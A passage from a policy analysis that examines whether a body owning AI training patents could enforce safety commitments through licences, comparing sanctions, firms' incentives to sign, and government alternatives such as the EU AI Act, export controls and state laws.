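Enforcement of the GPL shows how companies respond when an organisation with little money insists on licence terms. According to FOSS Force (2025), the first US lawsuit to enforce the GPL began in September 2007. In December 2009, the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software, sued 14 electronics companies. Linux Today's *The GPL Wins Again* reports that 13 of them settled or entered productive talks. The other, Westinghouse, did not comply, and the court ruled against it by default.

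These companies could comply fairly cheaply by publishing source code, whereas an AI developer that had to postpone a release for a month of tests would have more reason to fight. GPL breaches are also easier to find than breaches of an AI licence would be, because anyone who buys a television can examine the software inside it.

The Conservancy's case against the television maker Vizio has moved much more slowly. In 2018 the Conservancy bought a Vizio television that contained GPL software and asked for the source code. PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* counts six failed attempts by Vizio to supply it. The Conservancy sued in October 2021 as a customer, not as a copyright owner, arguing that the GPL is a contract that benefits anyone who receives the software.

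The court has decided several preliminary questions since then. In December 2023 it ruled that copyright law did not displace the contract claim, according to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024). Two years later, the Superior Court of California (2025) held that version 2 of the GPL did not oblige Vizio to let customers reinstall modified software in a way that kept their televisions working. The Conservancy replied that it had never claimed that it did.

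In February 2026 the court left the main dispute to a jury, including whether customers can enforce the licence at all (Baker Botts, *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*). It had cancelled an earlier trial date of 12 January with a few days' notice, which Kühn (2026) complained about in *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*. The new date was 10 August 2026, and no verdict appears to have been published since.

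A speaker in *The story of the Vizio lawsuit* says that instead of money, the Conservancy wants specific performance, a court order that would make Vizio hand over the code. The licensing body could similarly ask a court to make a developer run a missing test and deliver the results. Baker Botts notes that a non-profit that promotes a principle may struggle to prove financial harm, which makes such an order more attractive.

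The licence could also give certain safety organisations the right to enforce it, as the DVD licence did with film studios. They could then act on a breach even if the body was short of money or reluctant to offend a large licensee. Developers would probably resist this term, since they could face several lawsuits over one mistake.

### Complaints to websites that host models

A website can remove a model much faster than a court can. In 2022, a YouTuber trained a language model on posts from a message board notorious for hate speech and uploaded it to Hugging Face. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* recounts that the company's chief executive objected three days later and at first offered to keep the model online with more warnings, but without letting people try it on the site. Staff eventually blocked it completely. The site had no content policy for such a case, so the company relied on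 its own judgment rather than a licence.

Under US copyright law, a website that promptly removes material after a copyright owner complains avoids liability for hosting it. The person who uploaded the material can object, and the website must then normally restore it within 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues.

A licensing body could use this procedure against copies of its code. Using it against model weights would be risky while their copyright status is uncertain, because an owner that knowingly makes a false complaint can owe damages. Patent owners have no equivalent procedure, so a website could ignore a complaint about a training method. The procedure also would not affect a frontier developer that runs its models on its own servers.

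### Faster sanctions

Even a quick patent case is slow compared with the pace of AI releases. Bloomberg Law's *AU Optronics, Hisense Beat Phenix’s LCD Patent Claims at Trial* (2026) describes a Texas case that took 27 months to reach a jury verdict, from October 2023 to January 2026. A developer that released a model every four months would release six or seven in that time. The loser can still appeal after the verdict. The table gives rough times for the two kinds of case.

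| Stage | A licensee skips a safety test | An outsider uses the method |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | The same day for a public release; up to a year if only an audit would reveal it | Months or years, and perhaps never |
| Evidence | A few weeks, from records the licence makes available | Often a year or more, through a lawsuit |
| Decision | Weeks before an arbitrator; two to five years in court | Two to three years, plus any appeal |
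| Likely remedy | Suspension, loss of a deposit or an order to run the test | Damages, and occasionally an injunction |

Suspension is the fastest sanction. If the licence covers one training run at a time, the body can refuse permission for the next. If the body keeps a model on its own servers, it can cut off access within minutes. A developer that already knows the method could ignore a suspension, but it would be infringing the patent as well as breaking a contract. A wrongful suspension could seriously harm a developer, so an independent panel should review every suspension within a week or two.

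The body could also require each developer to leave a deposit with a bank and forfeit it after a serious breach. The less likely the body is to discover a breach, the larger the deposit has to be. Suppose a developer would gain $10 million by skipping a test, and the body has a one in four chance of finding out. A deposit of $20 million would not deter the developer, because the expected loss is only $5 million. The deposit would have to exceed $40 million. If better audits raised the chance of discovery to four in five, it would only have to exceed $12.5 million.

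Contract law makes large deposits difficult. US courts enforce a fixed sum for a breach only if it is a reasonable estimate of the owner's loss, and otherwise reject it as a penalty. An untested release might cause the body no measurable loss. The body could instead charge a high fee at the start and refund most of it as the developer completes each test. A court might still see this as a penalty, but the developer would have to sue to get its money back. A start-up that could not afford the fee might buy a guarantee from an insurer.

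Arbitration would give both sides a quicker decision. They agree in advance to accept the ruling of a private judge, who can have technical expertise. Under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, an emergency arbitrator normally issues an order within 15 days of receiving the file. US law allows arbitrators to rule on patent validity and infringement, and courts in most countries enforce arbitration awards. Arbitration is often confidential, so the licence should require the parties to publish the reasons for each decision, with trade secrets removed. Other developers could then see what the body expects of them.

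An outsider has not agreed to arbitration, paid a deposit or asked permission for its next training run. If it refuses to sign a licence after the body discovers its infringement, the body has to go to court.

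## Whether AI firms would sign, and what the scheme adds to law

A firm will sign the body's licence only if it prefers signing to its alternatives. The body can therefore demand burdensome safety commitments only if its intellectual property is hard to replace and risky to use without permission. Governments already have more direct ways to impose duties on AI developers, so the licence is most useful where no law applies yet.

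### A model of the decision to sign

The following model is an original simplification that comes from no published source, and its figures are only illustrative.

A firm interested in the body's method has three options:

- sign the licence, which costs C for the safety commitments plus a fee F
- use the cheapest lawful substitute, or do without, at a cost of K
- use the method without permission, with a probability p of being caught and losing L

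The firm signs if C + F is less than both K and pL, so the smaller of K and pL caps the total burden the body can impose.

Suppose the commitments cost $30 million, the fee is $1 million and the substitute costs $40 million. A firm that infringes has a 30 per cent chance of losing $150 million, an expected loss of $45 million. Signing costs $31 million, less than either alternative, so the firm signs. If a rival method appears that costs $10 million to adopt, the firm will choose that instead. To win it back, the body would have to cut the cost of the commitments below $9 million.

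Better detection would not solve this problem. Doubling p in the original example would raise the expected loss to $90 million, but the firm would still pay no more than $40 million to avoid using the substitute. Hiring more investigators increases the body's influence only while pL is smaller than K.

A low fee can also weaken the threat of a lawsuit, because a court may use it to set low damages. If L were only $20 million, the firm would rather infringe than sign at a cost of $31 million, even if it were certain to be caught.

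C includes only the cost of things the firm would not otherwise do. A test that the law already requires therefore adds nothing to C, but it doesn't improve safety either. Delay can add a great deal to C. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Ball argues that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. Suppose a model would earn $600 million in a six-month window that closes on a fixed date. Four weeks of testing would cost about $92 million in lost profit, more than twice the $40 million substitute. The body should therefore let developers run most tests while they are still preparing a model for release.

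### What firms have already agreed to

AI companies readily accept commitments that require little of them. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), each company promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the companies would work to stop their AI tools from hacking into other systems.

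These companies agreed to the accord without being offered a patent. But NPR notes that some of them were already taking the steps in it or had promised to, and Trump described it only as "morally binding", so C in the model was close to zero.

OpenAI has said it would accept more than this by law. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) supports annual audits, incident reports, protection for model weights and a compulsory government evaluation before the release of the most capable models. However, the evaluators could only recommend changes, and the developer would decide whether to release the model. If the evaluators missed their deadline, the developer could release it without penalty. A licence that let the body stop a release would therefore require something OpenAI has declined to offer. A company may also support a law that binds its competitors but be unwilling to accept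 the same duties alone.

### Who would stay out

Developers with their own methods have the least reason to sign. A frontier laboratory may already have a technique that saves nearly as much as the body's, so its K is low. Substitutes also appear quickly. Ball expects that an ability that takes enormous computing power to train today will need much less within six to 18 months. A licence that a developer finds attractive when it is offered could therefore be worthless to that developer within a year.

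For a firm that trains its models in a country where the body has no patent, pL is zero. It can use the method freely while licensed competitors pay for safety tests.

Dangerous abilities do not stay with the leading American companies. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, notes that researchers have used open-weight systems to reproduce the kind of vulnerability-finding that Anthropic's Mythos model does. People who download such a system might never train a large model themselves, so they would have no use for the method the body licenses.

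Other firms, such as start-ups with small training budgets, would save too little to make signing worthwhile. They could still build something dangerous by adapting a powerful model that someone else has published.

### Whether membership would snowball

Schmit and Wagner expect firms outside CAITE to struggle as more developers join it. The same could happen with a licensing body if its members shared their improvements, because staying out would mean giving up more useful technology.

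Suppose the substitute costs $10 million when nobody has signed, and each member's improvements add $4 million to the cost of staying out. Signing costs $31 million. A firm would join without being paid only after six others had, when staying out would cost $34 million. The body would have to pay the first firm more than $21 million to join, the second more than $17 million, and so on. The first six payments would total about $66 million.

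It would be cheaper to make the licence take effect only when seven firms had signed. Each firm would then know that it was joining six others, and none would need a subsidy. But seven could be most of the frontier developers, so two or three refusals might prevent the licence from taking effect.

The DVD and Bluetooth licences spread partly because manufacturers wanted their products to work with other companies' products. A training method, however, works just as well if only one developer uses it, so the AI licence would not become more useful to a firm as others sign unless members share valuable improvements.

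Staying out could become more profitable as membership grows. If nine developers wait four weeks for safety tests, the tenth can release its model first and take their customers. SAIL avoids this problem because its licence requires no safety tests, but several leading developers had not joined when it began.

### Whether the licence would bind only careful firms

The same licence may cost one developer much more than another. A careful developer that already runs most of the required tests might spend only another $5 million to comply, while a careless one would need to spend $30 million. If a substitute for the licensed intellectual property costs $10 million, only the careful developer signs. The body gains a licensee, but the developer that most needed to change its conduct does not change it.

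Voluntary safety pledges have this weakness too, and they can also put careful firms at a disadvantage. A licence gives those firms something in return. If the substitute costs $40 million, the careful developer saves $34 million by signing and the careless one saves $9 million. Both would sign, and the careful developer could use its larger saving to compete. This advantage shrinks when outsiders find a cheaper substitute.

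The body could try to attract careless firms by weakening the commitments until every firm could meet them. More firms might sign, but the scheme would do less for safety. The body should judge its success by how much licensees change their behaviour, for instance by counting the tests they would not otherwise have run and the faults those tests found.

### Whether the licence would speed up AI development

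A method that cuts training costs by a third lets a developer do 50 per cent more training with the same money. If the amount of training it could afford was already tripling every year, the method would bring its progress forward by about four and a half months. The safety commitments would need to prevent enough harm to justify this acceleration.

The effect on the pace of development depends on whether developers already use the method. If they do, and the body buys the patent later, the licence gives them new duties but no new abilities, as Stanford's recombinant DNA licence did for many companies. If the body instead buys a secret method and offers it to the whole industry, every licensee gains a new ability. This might help weaker developers catch up with the leader, who would then have less time to pause and fix a dangerous model.

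Ball argues that society needs broad use of advanced models to gain their economic and defensive benefits, and that developers need experience with real users to improve their safeguards. This is a reasonable argument for releasing models with good protections, but such releases do not require making the next model cheaper to train.

A body mainly concerned with safety should therefore prefer patents on methods already in wide use. It should be much more cautious about paying for new research into more powerful training, since the research could succeed even if few developers later accepted the licence.

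### Whether to put conditions on safety methods

The body could also own methods that make AI safer, such as a better way to detect when a model is deceiving its users. If it licensed these methods only to developers that accepted other commitments, some would refuse and go without them. Customers may not notice the difference, so K could be close to zero. The developers that cared least about safety would then also lack the best safety tools.

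Sometimes a developer badly needs a safety method for commercial reasons. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its Fable and Mythos models after the US government restricted them, partly because of a reported way to bypass Fable's safeguards. According to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, the government lifted the restrictions after the company added more safeguards. A patented method for strengthening those safeguards could have been very valuable to Anthropic in the weeks the restrictions lasted.

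Even then, withholding the method to get promises about future models would leave a current model less safe. The body should normally offer safety methods free and without conditions, except perhaps a request to report any flaws users find.

It is not always clear which methods belong in this group. Training models with human feedback began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots much more useful. The body would have to judge each method by its likely effects, and could attach stricter terms to methods that mainly increase a model's abilities.

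### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act is the strongest direct alternative. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

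To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the company broke its duties intentionally or negligently. It does not have to prove how the company trained its model, or defend a patent in court. A company would also have to give up the European market to avoid the Act, since inventing a substitute for the body's method would not exempt it.

A licence could still add duties, such as the draft licence's common pass mark and its full tests before internal use. But the EU could add the same duties by amending its rules.

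### Federal testing and access decisions in the United States

The US government mostly relies on agreements with developers. Its testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). Hatheway argues that the voluntary evaluations under these agreements are not independent of industry influence.

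On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes classified tests and possible government access for up to 30 days. The order also bars mandatory federal permits for releasing models, as a White House official stressed in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

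But ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models under export control law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a permit before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

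The Commerce Department ended the restrictions on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. The episode lasted 18 days, barely enough time to begin a patent lawsuit.

The government applied no published safety standard. Officials considered the weakness in Fable's safeguards serious, while Anthropic said that it revealed only minor software flaws and that other public models could find them too. Rozenshtein thinks the legal basis was plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet clearly counts as an export. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the government might argue that dangerous answers from a model are controlled technology, but its letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such answers.

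Later that month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The limits ended in July. The White House official said the company had never needed permission, but Ball considers the arrangement a compulsory permit system in practice.

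Both descriptions are partly right. No general rule required a permit, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. A licensing body could give developers more certainty by publishing its tests, giving reasons and allowing appeals. But it could not stop the government from restricting a model that had passed. The government finalised its own testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

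### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that regulate the largest frontier developers. OpenAI considers the three laws similar enough to form the basis of a federal law. A state can enforce its law without showing that a developer used anyone's property. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its law, SB 53.

That fine is small for a frontier developer. A company that could save $10 million by skipping a step in its published safety framework might accept the fine. If it also stood to lose a licence worth $40 million, it would have a much stronger reason to comply. A licensing body could therefore strengthen a state law by making compliance a term of its licence.

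Congress might remove these state duties. A House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A related bill, the FRONTIER Act, proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). A statute overriding state AI laws would probably leave ordinary patent licences in force, though that would depend on its wording. The licence could then preserve some duties if Congress removed the state rules without adopting strong federal ones.

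### Computing power and public contracts

Conditions on computing power can reach developers that need nothing from a licensing body, because even a company that can switch training methods still needs chips to train a large AI model. In the model, K is therefore extremely high. The US government has already used export control letters to block sales of advanced chips to China with immediate effect. Officials needed to know where the chips were going, but did not need to know which algorithm the buyer would run.

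Export controls do not ordinarily cover chips sold within the United States, so Congress might need to pass a law before the government could impose safety conditions on American buyers. A developer that already owns enough chips could also ignore conditions on new sales. As training becomes more efficient, a company can build a dangerous model with fewer chips, so officials would have to keep lowering the threshold.

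Public contracts would be easier to use. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that have not been through a recognised safety evaluation, and stop buying products that rely on them for sensitive work. The government has already set conditions on the AI it uses. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) cites a July 2025 order against federal use of models with ideological biases.

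A supplier would have to show that it met the condition, so the government would not need to investigate first. If a company expected to make $50 million from federal work, it would pay for $30 million of tests even if the government bought no patents. Ball thinks large companies and insurers might also avoid developers that lacked a safety certificate. But a developer with few government customers could ignore the condition, at least until other buyers adopted it.

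Governments can also use contracts as a political weapon. When the export controls took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the Pentagon's earlier decision to exclude Anthropic. If an independent body certified suppliers under published rules, an administration would find it harder to disguise a political dispute as a safety decision.

The table compares these routes with a property licence.

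| Route | Who must comply | Speed | Proof needed | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market | Duties already apply; investigations take longer | A breach of the Act | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal of the model |
| US voluntary testing | Developers that agree | Up to 30 days of government access before release | None | No formal penalty |
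| US export control letter | The company named, when it gives access to foreign nationals | Immediate | No published safety standard | Penalties for exporting without a permit |
| State laws | Mainly large frontier developers | Duties apply once the law takes effect; fines take longer | A breach of the state's law | Fines, up to $1 million per violation in California |
| Conditions on computing power | Buyers of chips or large cloud services | Immediate for new sales | That the buyer or its planned use fails the condition | Refusal to supply |
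| Public contracts | Suppliers to government | From the next contract | The supplier must show that it complies | Lost sales |
| Property licence | Firms that sign; infringers can face a lawsuit | Days to suspend a licensee; years to sue an outsider | A breach, or a valid patent and proof of use | Suspension, loss of a deposit or damages |

### Where a property licence would help

The licence would add most in a country that has reliable patent courts but no law requiring AI safety tests. It could also make existing promises enforceable. For example, the September accord commits its signatories to appoint an independent auditor but sets no penalty for those that don't. A licence could require the appointment and let the body see the auditor's report. A developer would accept these terms only if it wanted the intellectual property enough.

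A licence could also serve as a stopgap until a legislature acts, which was the NIH's reason for accepting its condition on recombinant DNA patents. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) warn that rules written too early are hard to change, and that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years. They recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well later.

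A licensing body could help with that preparation by training auditors and, as with insulin, giving the legislature tests that had already worked.

But a government can build this expertise without owning patents. It could give CAISI a permanent budget and better-paid staff, as OpenAI recommends, or fund independent laboratories at universities, as Hatheway prefers. Either would help even if every frontier developer refused the body's licence. Buying intellectual property makes sense only if it persuades developers to accept duties or inspections they would otherwise refuse.

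The body would also need to start licensing quickly. Finding a suitable patent, checking that it would survive in court and negotiating with developers could easily take two years, and if Congress passed a testing law in that time, the licence might add very little in the United States. A government that wanted a temporary measure would do better to start with one existing patent on a widely used method and a short list of tests than to assemble a large portfolio first.
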